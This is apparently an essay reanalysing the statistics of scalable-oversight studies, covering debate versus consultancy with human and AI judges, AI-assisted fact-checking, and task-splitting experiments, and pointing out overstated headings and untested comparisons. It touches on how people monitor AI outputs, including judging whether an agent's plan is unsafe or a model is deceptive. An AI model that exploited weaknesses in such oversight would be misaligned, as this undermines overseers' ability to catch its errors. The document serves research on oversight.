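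where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a correct judgment and the logit is the logarithm of its odds. $B$ stands for the judge's belief group, $D$ for the protocol and $L$ for experience with language models. The term $u_i$ is the participant's general accuracy. The coefficient that matters is $\beta_3$, which measures how much the benefit of debate depends on belief.

The result is an odds ratio of 1.55, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). Based on the raw percentages, debate multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.95 for mainstream judges and 1.24 for skeptics, a ratio of about 1.6. The interval is compatible with a benefit for mainstream judges that is nearly three times the skeptics' on this scale, or slightly smaller than the skeptics'.

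Allowing for repeated judgments with the same pessimistic design effect of 1.6 as before would raise the p-value for the difference between the groups from 0.10 to about 0.19 and widen the interval for skeptical judges to about −6 to +16 points. The actual loss of precision appears smaller, because the model's published interval for the interaction is only about 3% wider than one calculated from the percentages as if every session were independent.

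That may be too optimistic, because the model leaves out two kinds of dependence. If the same people judged under both protocols, some might benefit from debate much more than others, and $u_i$ does not allow for that. The model also has no term for the claim, so it treats different people's judgments of the same claim as independent.

Two more models compare the belief groups within each protocol. In consultancy, the odds ratio for mainstream against skeptical judges was 0.70 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.10, p = 0.11). In debate, it was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71, p = 0.66). Rahman and colleagues conclude from these numbers, in the passage's heading, that "Debate equalizes performance across belief groups while consultancy favors skeptical views".

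The heading presents one nonsignificant result as a difference and the other as equality. The text below it likewise states that mainstream judges "demonstrated lower accuracy" in consultancy and that accuracy in debate was "virtually identical". The observed accuracies in debate were close. But if skeptics are right 69% of the time, an odds ratio between 0.71 and 1.71 corresponds to mainstream accuracy anywhere from 61% to 79%. An equivalence test with any reasonably narrow range would have failed.

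The two models also differ in their controls, which makes their odds ratios harder to compare. The consultancy model adjusts for political stance, while the debate model instead adjusts for whether the judge lives in an urban, suburban or rural area. The researchers made this choice partly by stepwise selection, which adds or drops variables according to how well the resulting model fits the data. P-values calculated afterward tend to be too small, because the calculation doesn't account for the selection. The adjustments seem to have changed little here, since the raw percentages give almost the same two odds ratios.

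The paper uses more careful wording later in the passage, where it says that the interaction "suggests this pattern" and that debate "may equalize performance", and prints the interval beside both phrases. It then says that this "helps explain" why debate's advantage appears larger among mainstream judges. The interaction cannot explain that difference in advantage, because the two are the same quantity on different scales. A reader who takes them for separate findings will count the same weak evidence twice.

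### Belief groups among the AI judges

In the second half of the study, Rahman and colleagues repeated the human sessions with AI judges, some of which had personas based on the participants' demographics and beliefs. They measured how often the AI judge agreed with the person. Without personas, agreement in debate was 70.4% for skeptical participants and 65.5% for mainstream ones, each marked as significant at p < 0.01. They concluded that debate without personas models skeptics "more accurately".

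Those p-values compare each rate with 50%, the agreement expected by chance, not with the other rate. Assuming 224 debates per group, the 4.9-point difference has an interval from about −4 to +14 points (p = 0.27). The same is true of consultancy with personas, where the authors describe stronger agreement with mainstream participants (67.4% versus 62.0%), but the difference has a p-value of about 0.23.

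A comparison between AI and human judges is better supported. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates, against 70.1% for people, which the paper calls "comparable". If each figure comes from 448 independent judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 points either way. That does not establish that the two are equal, but it excludes a gap as large as the 8.4 points by which the best AI judges with personas outperformed people, so "comparable" is fair.

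## The 2026 study that read the same p-value in two ways

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues released *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Like Rahman and colleagues, they recorded what judges believed before and after a debate. In neighboring sentences of their introduction, they cite the same adjusted p-value, 1.0, for two opposite claims, that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics" and that consultancy "does not improve accuracy". The data are too imprecise to establish either claim.

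### One judgment per person

The researchers recruited judges through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the answers of 507. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models. Judges first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research into them. They answered again after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant.

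The study had five conditions. In one, judges questioned a consultant. In the other four, they read a debate. One of these groups then answered the same specific question again, and another answered a question about a related subtopic, to test whether the debate's effect carried over. The last two groups answered again and then discussed the question, one with other people and the other with two AI models.

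Each person judged only once, so a few very good or very bad judges could not dominate the results. Carro and colleagues also published how many answers changed in each direction, so readers can reconstruct the counts.

| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change, with 95% interval | Unadjusted p | Published adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
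| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | +16.3 points (+7 to +26) | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | +7.9 points (−4 to +20) | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | −2.5 points (−17 to +12) | 0.86 | 1.0 |

The intervals and unadjusted p-values are calculated from the reconstructed counts and treat people as independent. For debate on the same question and for consultancy, the p-value comes from an exact McNemar test, which uses only the answers that changed. For the related question, the questions before and after the debate were different, so the p-value comes from comparing final accuracy with 50%, as the researchers did.

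The 16-point gain after debate is significant even after adjustment, but it is the largest of three measurements of the same effect. People in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered again before any discussion began. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points (127 people) and 3.8 points (105 people). Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with a 95% interval from about 5 to 16 and p below 0.001. The evidence that people were more accurate after reading a debate is stronger than the published p = 0.028 suggests, but the true gain is probably closer to 10 points than to 16.

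### How 0.14 and 0.86 both became 1.0

Carro and colleagues adjusted their p-values with Holm's method, which multiplies smaller p-values by larger numbers. Their results for AI judges make good worked examples because readers can calculate both the unadjusted p-values and the multipliers from the published percentages. Four models judged debates with and without an instruction to hold a particular belief, which makes eight tests. The table shows the five smallest p-values, with the unadjusted ones calculated from reconstructed counts.

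| Judge | Assigned a belief? | Unadjusted p | Multiplier | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | < 0.001 | 8 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.003 | 7 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 0.007 | 6 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 0.031 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0.40 | 4 | 1.0 |

Four times 0.40 is 1.6, which the cap lowers to 1. The three remaining tests have unadjusted p-values between 0.65 and 1, and their adjusted values are also 1. These adjusted values would be 1 even with a multiplier of one, because a smaller p-value has already reached the cap.

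The tests on people seem to have belonged to a larger family of tests, since one of them has an unadjusted p-value of about 0.0115 and a published adjusted value of 0.242, which is 21 times as large. Multiplying by eight is enough to raise 0.14 above 1, and multiplying by two is enough for 0.86. Once both are capped at 1, a reader cannot tell that the result for the related question (0.14) leaned toward a benefit while the result for consultancy (0.86) was very close to zero.

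Wright (1992), in *Adjusted p-values for simultaneous inference*, proposed reporting adjusted p-values so that readers could compare each one with a chosen threshold, a narrower purpose than many readers assume. Rejecting only the hypotheses whose adjusted values fall below the threshold limits the chance of any false positive in the whole set of tests. According to SAS's *p-Value Adjustments*, stepwise methods do not always require every test, but SAS's software adjusts every p-value anyway. An adjusted p-value of 1.0 may therefore belong to a test that the procedure did not need.

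The simplest remedy is to print both the unadjusted and adjusted p-values. Carro and colleagues do this in an appendix table on panels of AI judges, where unadjusted values of 0.109 and 0.884 both have an adjusted value of 1.0. For their results on people, they report only adjusted values.

Even the unadjusted p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence, because it favors an effect over no effect by at most about 1.3 to 1, using the upper limit applied earlier to the 2023 result. The consultancy result has a p-value of 0.86 but is still compatible with an improvement of up to 12 points, which is more than the combined estimate for debate. Carro and colleagues had some reason to be more hopeful about the related question than about consultancy, but not enough to call one a benefit and the other a lack of improvement.

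### The inference of transfer

In their results, the researchers support the claim of transfer by comparing the two debate conditions. Final accuracy was 57.6% on the same question and 58.4% on a related one, a difference of −0.8 points with a published interval from −15.0 to +13.3. They call this interval "wide and centered around zero" and, in the same sentence, say it suggests the benefit transfers.

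The interval is far too wide for that conclusion. If reading a debate taught people nothing about related questions, their accuracy on those questions would be about 50%, because each has only two answers and most people know little about the topics. That is 7.6 points below their accuracy on the question debated, a difference well inside the interval. The data are therefore compatible with both complete transfer and none. Showing that the two accuracies were about the same would have required an equivalence test, which these data would have failed with any useful margin.

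Comparing only final accuracies also ignores the groups' different starting points. People who later answered the same question started at 41.3% and gained 16.3 points, while those who answered a related question started at 50.6% and gained 7.9. The second gain is about half the first, but the 8.4-point difference between them has a standard error of 7.8, so the estimate that half the benefit carried over is just as unreliable as the claim of full transfer.

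The other evidence for transfer is the comparison with chance. The published interval for accuracy on the related question runs from 49% to 67%, adjusted for similar answers among people who judged the same topic. If transfer had been complete, with a true accuracy of 57.6%, an exact test on 89 people would have reached significance only about one time in four, even without that adjustment.

Comparing final accuracy with chance can also mislead readers about who benefited. Accuracy fell slightly, from 73.2% to 70.7%, among people who began with a correct general belief, and rose almost 17 points, from 31.3% to 47.9%, among those who began with a mistaken one. The adjusted p-values are 0.242 for the first group and 1.0 for the second. The first group has the smaller p-value, even though it got worse, because its final accuracy was further from 50%. A comparison group that answered the related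 question without reading any debate would have given a much clearer test.

The wording is most cautious in the conclusion, where the benefits "appeared to transfer", and least cautious in the introduction, which states the transfer as fact. An accurate sentence would report 58% accuracy on the related question with its interval, and add that the study was too small to show whether any benefit transferred.

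### The missing test of debate against consultancy

The first finding in the results is headed "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not". The paper bases this on accuracy changing significantly after debate but not after consultancy, which compares significance labels. At the start of the results, the researchers name two tests for differences between protocols, Fisher's exact test for final accuracy and the Mann–Whitney test for each person's change in accuracy. But the paper does not report either test of debate against consultancy for human judges.

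The published counts allow both comparisons, which give different results. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, a difference of 8.9 points with an interval from −6 to +24. The usual test of two proportions gives p = 0.24, and Fisher's test gives about 0.3. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 points with consultancy, a difference of 18.8 points with an interval from about 2 to 36. A simple test of this difference gives p = 0.03 and the Mann–Whitney test gives 0.04, both before any adjustment.

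The comparisons disagree because the debate group started 10 points behind. Comparing only final accuracy ignores this gap and may understate the benefit of debate. Comparing changes in accuracy may overstate it, because part of the gap was probably bad luck. People who guess are right about half the time, so a group whose first guesses were unusually poor will tend to do better on the second attempt even without a debate. The initial gap has a p-value of about 0.19, so chance could easily have produced it.

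A common compromise is a regression that adjusts each person's final answer for their initial one. On the reconstructed counts, it gives debate an advantage of about 12 points, with an interval from −2 to +27 and p = 0.09. Another approach uses all 324 people who answered again after a debate. They started at 48.5%, much closer to the consultancy group's 51.3%, so the two comparisons nearly agree, with debate ahead by 9.9 points in final accuracy (p = 0.11) and 12.7 points in the change (p = 0.10).

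Debate probably beat consultancy, and this experiment's estimates are close to the 10-point advantages in the 2023 and 2025 studies. But the experiment could not establish that alone, because with groups of 92 and 80 people, the true difference in final accuracy had to be at least about 21 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance how many people they needed to detect whether the effect of the protocol depended on prior belief across all five conditions. Assuming a medium-sized effect by a conventional standard, they needed at least 200 people, or 40 per condition. This calculation was not designed for a direct comparison of debate with consultancy, which, with groups that small, would have reliably detected only differences of about 31 points or more.

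The groups may also have differed in ways that can't be corrected for using the published counts. The researchers recruited separately for each of the five experiments, and pay averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate on the same question. They recruited about 690 people and excluded more than a quarter, some for failing an attention check that came after the debate or consultancy. They also removed some people at random to balance the two belief groups, but 60% of the consultancy judges still began with a correct general belief, compared with 51% of the debate judges.

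People corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers (35%) after debate and 16 of 39 (41%) after consultancy. Of the answers that were right at the start, people abandoned 4 of 38 (11%) after debate and 18 of 41 (44%) after consultancy (p ≈ 0.002). On these figures, debate's advantage was that people rarely abandoned a correct answer, which makes sense because a consultant who defended the wrong statement had no opponent. The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate, but they corrected them about as often after consultancy. The comparison of initially correct answers was not planned, so another study should confirm it, but it is the kind of evidence that the 2025 study's claim about skeptical judges needed.

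### Less confident judges

Another heading reads that judges with lower confidence before the debate "benefit more from debate". The researchers split the judges into less and more confident groups at three cutoffs, the median and confidence scores of 50 and 70. The less confident group gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more each time. All the tests gave p above 0.15.

The difference is small compared with its uncertainty. If the analysis covered the 219 people who judged a debate alone or before a discussion, and the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval would extend about 12 points on either side of the estimate. Less confident judges might have gained anywhere from 8 points less to 16 points more than confident ones. The agreement between the three splits adds little evidence, because they sort the same people and most end up in the same group each time.

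The text under the heading is much better than the heading. There, Carro and colleagues give the differences and the p-values, and conclude that the evidence "is not statistically conclusive at this sample size". In the discussion, they again call the larger gains nonsignificant and say that an interpretation drawing on them is tentative. But in the introduction they state without qualification that their analyses "show" the effect, so a reader who stops there will take the effect for a finding.

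The appendix handles a similar pattern well. People with a mistaken general belief gained more than people with a correct one in every debate condition. When the debate and the final question were about the same subtopic, the mistaken group's accuracy rose by 24 points, with 13 answers changing from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The unadjusted p-value is about 0.007, but the adjusted one is 0.163. Carro and colleagues write that the pattern "should be read as descriptive", because people who start with low accuracy have more room to improve and none of the changes within the belief groups remains significant after correction. This wording reports a suggestive result without presenting it as established, and the heading about confidence needed the same caution.

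### Do weaker AI models fail to benefit?

The second half of the title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. The researchers tested eight models as judges. In trials where the judge was not told to hold any belief, the models from the large companies were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. To create more mistakes for debate to correct, the researchers also ran trials in which they told the judge to hold a general belief, which was true in half the cases. An asterisk marks the changes that are significant after adjustment.

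| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8%* |
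| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 44.2% → 39.8% |

These 16 results include three significant gains and two significant losses, so the title is wrong as a general statement. The abstract is more accurate. It describes the results as mixed and says that debate brings no comparable gains "in most settings". The title could just as easily have said "But Results for Weaker AI Models Are Mixed".

The title also contrasts AI models with people, which requires a test of the difference between them. Some models did differ from people. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.3 points without an assigned belief, about 16 points worse than the combined 10-point gain for people, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). But Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs gained 9.9 points, almost exactly as much as people did. Some of the nonsignificant results also prove little. In one of them, Gemini 3 Flash without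 an assigned belief corrected six of its 14 wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones.

The three small open models strongly favored whichever argument came first. Carro and colleagues report this effect clearly and attribute most of the losses among these models to it. Each debate appeared twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. This is a serious weakness in a judge, but it differs from being unable to learn from opposing arguments.

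The researchers acknowledge another limitation in the trials with assigned beliefs. They told the models to take the belief into account and ignore their general knowledge, but also to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction. The people in the study had no such instructions.

Another heading says of AI judges that "Debate does not outperform consultancy". It covers only Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 2.4 points without an assigned belief and 2.8 points with one. If the judgments were independent, the intervals would run from −6 to +11 and from −4 to +10, so neither result rules out an advantage about as large as the one estimated for people. Other evidence suggests that debate has an advantage when some weaker models are the judges. *When does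 debate help a weak judge?* found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and math when the judge was above a certain level of ability, including when Gemini 3 Flash judged a stronger Gemini model.

### The study in the Argentine press

Newspapers in Argentina covered the study in December 2026, shortly before its presentation at NeurIPS. Perfil's *Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre si* (2026) reported the uncertain results carefully. It said that no improvements were recorded with a single consultant, which describes what happened without claiming that consultancy cannot help. It also said that some AI judges improved, others made no progress and others got worse, which summarizes the results better than the research paper's title does.

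Costas (2026), in *Científicos de la UBA hallaron una paradoja de la inteligencia artificial*, likewise wrote that AI judges showed no consistent improvements. But the article's full headline is about explaining where AI fails more than humans. In the study's main condition, people were right 57.6% of the time after debate, while all five models from the large companies scored at least 78.9% when they had no assigned belief. The AI judges could gain less from debate partly because they made fewer mistakes to begin with.

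Carro herself went further than the data in an interview printed in La Arena's *la UBA pregunta “cómo supervisar sistemas que sean más inteligentes que nosotros”* (2026). She said that deliberating together helps people reach the truth but does not help AI systems. In the experiment, the people who deliberated had already improved by reading the debate, and their accuracy then slipped from 63.0% to 62.2% after discussion. The clearest benefit of deliberation was among AI judges. The accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed up to five different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation (adjusted p = 0.006), although panels of copies of one model did not improve. Carro may have been describing the whole procedure of debate followed by discussion, which took people from 52.0% to 62.2%, but the adjusted p-value for that gain was 0.369.

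## Null and uncertain results in amplification and AI-assistance studies

Besides debate, researchers have tested giving the overseer a single AI assistant and splitting a hard question into steps that different people can judge. Experiments on these methods often vary only one component, such as whether the assistant shows its sources. A null result may then apply only to that component, with the method as a whole still untested.

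### Guidelines for checking an AI's answer

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues released *Confirmation bias* in 2025 and published a revised version at the AAAI conference in 2026. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually right, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received research guidelines, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

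People with the guidelines were right 73% of the time (standard deviation 6 points) and people without them 74% (4 points), with p = 0.19. The researchers give no interval for the difference, but if each group had 53 people, the standard error is 1.0 point, the p-value implies an unrounded difference of about −1.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from −3.3 to +0.7.

Few null results in this field are this precise. The researchers planned for a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of about 8 points, or four more correct answers per person. The upper end of the interval is a benefit of only a third of an answer. Much of that precision probably comes from participants deferring to GPT-4. Someone who accepted all of its answers would have scored exactly 75%, and most scores were close to that.

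The AAAI abstract warns that the null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". This is right about scope, because both groups had GPT-4's answer and the comparison tested only the effect of adding guidelines. The guidelines were also mediocre. Experts who reviewed them for the questions GPT-4 got wrong judged only 39% of those guidelines likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. GPT-4 got just 12 questions wrong, and the interval does not account for the possibility that guidelines would work better on other errors.

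The researchers could have made a stronger claim about the guidelines. They write that they "found no evidence" of improvement, which would also be true of a study too small to detect any. Their data are good evidence that these guidelines brought no worthwhile improvement on these questions.

The guidelines may even have done harm, but the evidence for this is weaker than one of the p-values suggests. The researchers measured how much each person's log-odds for the correct answer rose between the first and last judgment. A test on one average per person gives a difference of −0.17 (p = 0.09). A mixed-effects model of the same data gives almost the same difference, −0.16, but with p = 0.010. The model accounts for differences between people in general accuracy but not in how much they improve, so it treats each person's 48 changes as more independent than they are. Its standard error is 0.060,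 compared with about 0.094 for the simpler test, which is safer to rely on.

The participants came in two waves. The group with guidelines did significantly worse on all three main measures in the first wave (67 people) and on none in the second (39 people). The researchers suggest that new instructions and a bonus for correct answers may have removed the disadvantage, though they note that the second wave was smaller. A direct test using the published figures gives p of about 0.15 for the difference between the waves, so that difference may be due to chance.

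The researchers also recruited ten people who worked without AI help, and describe their 73% accuracy as "comparable" to that of the other groups. The standard deviation was 12 points, so with ten people the 95% confidence interval extends nearly 9 points either way. The researchers do label this group exploratory.

### An advantage reported as none

The abstract also reports "no overall advantage" in a preliminary experiment. In that experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting freely with GPT-3.5, and half of them first read an argument by the model for each answer. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The published intervals for the two groups imply an interval of about −2 to +10 points for the 4-point difference. The sample did show an advantage, and it could be large enough to matter. The abstract therefore uses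 the same phrase for a null result that excludes a gain of even 1 point and for this one, which is compatible with a gain of 10.

The preregistered test was whether accuracy improved more with the arguments than without them. The coefficient reported for this test, −0.12 (p = 0.43), appears to be the gap between the groups before anyone had seen an argument, because only that reading fits the overall starting accuracy of 55%. If so, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points with the arguments and 13 without. If the answers are treated as independent, the interval for this 7-point difference is about −3 to +17.

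An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped when GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong (p < 0.001). The 2025 abstract mentions this benefit, but the AAAI abstract does not. The researchers say they found no matching loss when the model was right, but their figures imply a small one. People gave 192 answers to questions the model had got wrong, and 72 of those answers were correct. The arguments must have raised accuracy on those questions by at least 23 percentage points for a simple test to give p < 0.001. Since overall accuracy rose by only 4 points, it must have fallen by about 2 points on the questions the model got right.

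### Eight people and an encouraging result

The preliminary experiment followed up a much more optimistic one from Anthropic. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, asked people to answer four-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialized subjects. The others came from QuALITY and had a five-minute limit each.

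| | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

The abstract states that assisted people "substantially outperform" both the model and their own unaided performance. The results section contains no significance test or interval. The analysis of each task included only four participants, who answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

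Still, a rough calculation supports most of the claim. It makes the most pessimistic assumption about the questions, that the four answers to each carry no more information than one. The advantage over the best model result is then about 10 points on each task, with intervals from roughly 1 to 18. The advantage over unaided people is 18 points on MMLU (5 to 31) and 28 on QuALITY (15 to 41).

The weakest comparison is between the combined votes on MMLU. Their accuracy was 66% without assistance and 78% with it, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 24 points (p = 0.06). Bowman and colleagues also point out that four people voting without help matched the best model result.

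None of these intervals accounts for differences between people. All eight participants beat the best model result, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time if each had an even chance of doing so. On either task alone, four out of four is not significant. Bowman and colleagues had also removed one person from each group of five for scoring far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They removed them because the design requires people who lack the relevant skill, but they list the removal as a limitation that makes failures of assistance harder to observe. If those two had gained nothing from the model, including them would have cut the average benefit by a fifth.

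The abstract calls the results "an encouraging sign" that present models are good enough for studying oversight, and the paper gives six reasons not to trust the method with more capable systems. The paper describes the implications of its results more carefully than the results themselves.

### Why did the assistant help?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts of these conversations. On MMLU, participants sent fewer messages before correct answers than before wrong ones (4.5 on average against 5.6, p = 0.013). The researchers suggest that participants answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, which would stop being useful oversight once the model knew more than they did. This is plausible, but hard questions probably cause both long conversations and wrong answers, so the correlation only weakly supports it.

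The paper reports no significant relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on QuALITY, and concludes that its analyses "reveal a task-dependent relationship". That conclusion treats a difference in significance as a difference in effect. In the paper's replication with a stronger model, each extra message lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.16 on MMLU (p < 0.001) and by 0.14 on QuALITY (p = 0.159). These estimates are nearly identical, and the second is nonsignificant because conversations about QuALITY varied much less in length, which makes the effect of length harder to estimate. In the original data the estimates were further apart, at 0.07 and 0.003.

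### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research nonprofit Ought tested dividing the evaluation of an argument among several judges. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with quotations (a tree of depth 1) or with subclaims, each backed by quotations (depth 2), and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

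The procedure classified 33 of 51 claims correctly at depth 1 (65%) and 34 of 49 at depth 2 (69%). If the two sets of claims were independent, the 5-point difference would have an interval from −14 to +23 points. Ought writes, "Our results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly." This wording is good because it describes a limit of the evidence without denying the effect. A later remark that there is not "much differentiation" between the depths is slightly too strong for these data.

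The summary is more confident about the method itself, which it says "can distinguish between some valid and invalid arguments". At depth 2, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones (p = 0.002, Fisher's test). But the researchers chose the passing threshold, and the way of combining several judges' ratings, after seeing the data. With two other settings they report, accuracy was 59% and 55%, neither significantly different from guessing. They disclose all this, call the method "brittle" and the analysis exploratory, and recommend fixing the settings in advance next time.

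A reader asked under Owain_Evans's LessWrong post announcing the experiment what had happened and what it implied about the viability of such schemes. Ought's null result implies very little about their viability, because it concerns one extra layer of subclaims in short arguments about film reviews, and 49 trees were too few to measure the effect of that layer.

### Nine versions of one assistant

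In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested components more systematically. They asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and had a second AI rate each sentence too. They accepted this AI's confident ratings and gave the remaining sentences to people, an approach they call hybridization. On the 280 sentences with the least confident ratings, they compared nine versions of an assistant with no assistance, using about 72 people per condition.

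Unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time. The assistant that showed only search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3% (p = 0.023). No other version helped significantly (all p > 0.22). A Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons would raise the p-value of 0.023 to 0.21, so even that improvement would no longer be significant. The nonsignificant results are also uncertain. The published result for the successful version implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the other versions had similar standard errors, their estimates lay within about 2 points of the baseline, and several of their intervals probably included a benefit of 4 points, the same as the successful version's. Jain and colleagues also tested some versions directly against each other, and people did better with the quotations than with a short debate between two AI ratings (p = 0.003).

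They are less careful about over-reliance, which they define as people doing worse with the assistant than without it on the sentences it rated incorrectly. Accuracy on these sentences was significantly lower when people saw the AI's verdict with its confidence (p = 0.042). It was also lower, but not significantly, with the verdict alone and with versions that left out the verdict (p-values above 0.054). They infer that people over-rely on a verdict when it comes with other information. But p-values of 0.042 and 0.054 reflect almost equally strong evidence, so the inference needs a direct comparison between the conditions.

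The paper found no significant loss of accuracy for the three least leading versions (all p > 0.181) and says the findings "confirm" that these forms mislead people less. The evidence is strongest for the quotations, where accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0% on sentences the AI had wrong. If the smallest p-value belongs to the largest coefficient, the standard error is about 0.12 on the log-odds scale, and the 95% confidence interval for the quotations runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of 8. That excludes serious harm on these sentences, but it allows a small loss or a gain, so the paper's claim that this version "does not affect performance" is too strong.

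The abstract says that an AI assistant "further improves" people's accuracy. The main support is a rise in the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3% (p = 0.001), but the assisted ratings came from a later round than the unassisted ones. The unassisted accuracy of the same pool of people rose with practice from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, so practice probably explains part of the combined system's gain.

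In the last round, the quotations no longer had a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.647), and a version with the AI's verdict and confidence did statistically significant harm (p = 0.004). The abstract mentions neither result, and the list of contributions mentions both but states that the quotations stop helping as people improve. If the standard error was the same as for the harmful version, the confidence interval for the quotations' effect extends about 4 points on either side of an estimate close to zero, so it may still include the 4-point benefit from the earlier round.

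### Less than one question ahead

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked at 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure. When people saw the model's two likeliest answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, "surpassing AI alone (37.7%)", according to the abstract. That lead of 0.6 points is less than one question. Even if human and model scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends nearly 9 points either way, so the data cannot show whether people with assistance were more accurate than the model alone.

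The same abstract more cautiously reports a null result about hybridization, which means choosing between human and AI answers according to confidence. Hybridization scored 0.4 points higher than the AI alone on 952 questions, a gain Xu and colleagues call "only modest". They list the study's post-hoc power of 5.4% to detect this effect as a limitation. That figure, like any power calculated from the observed difference, only restates the p-value, which is about 0.85 here.

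The figure also makes the study look less informative than it is, because it matches a calculation that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. The system used the AI's own answer on at least 93% of the questions, so the two sets could differ on at most about 67 questions. A paired calculation gives an interval no wider than about −1.3 to +2.1 points. This supports "modest" quite well for this way of choosing between answers, but it does not apply to better ways, since an ideal choice would have gained 8.9 points.

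They explain the limited benefit of assistance by again comparing a significant result with a nonsignificant one. Seeing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.213), and they conclude that exposure to the model's answers causes over-reliance. The p-values imply standard errors of about 6.3 and 4.3 points, so the 12.1-point difference between the two gains has a 95% interval from −3 to +27 and a p-value of about 0.11. The AI was wrong on 62% of these questions, so about a third of the overall improvement came from those questions, where over-reliance should have lowered accuracy.

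Another experiment in the paper tested subtask delegation, in which the model breaks up the question and people answer the parts it is unsure about. The introduction says that this "fails on deception detection" because accuracy did not change. But the low-confidence subset contained only about 31 deception-detection questions, too few to rule out a 25-point change in accuracy in either direction.

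### A small average that hides two large effects

Much stronger evidence of over-reliance came in October 2026. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer was scored for accuracy. Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% when people saw up to three candidate answers, and 64.5% with an improved form of subtask delegation.

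| Study and type of assistance | Change overall | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, two answers | +9.9 points | +17.4 | +5.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, up to three answers | −0.8 points | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi and colleagues, subtask delegation | +2.0 points | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The overall change in accuracy with candidate answers has an interval from about −3 to +1 points, treating questions as independent, which suggests that the assistance made little difference on average. But where the model was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, with an interval for the loss from about 13 to 19 points, and gains on the other questions offset this loss. The average is a poor measure if the human's purpose is to catch the model's errors, because even a precise null result on the average cannot rule out a large effect on those errors.

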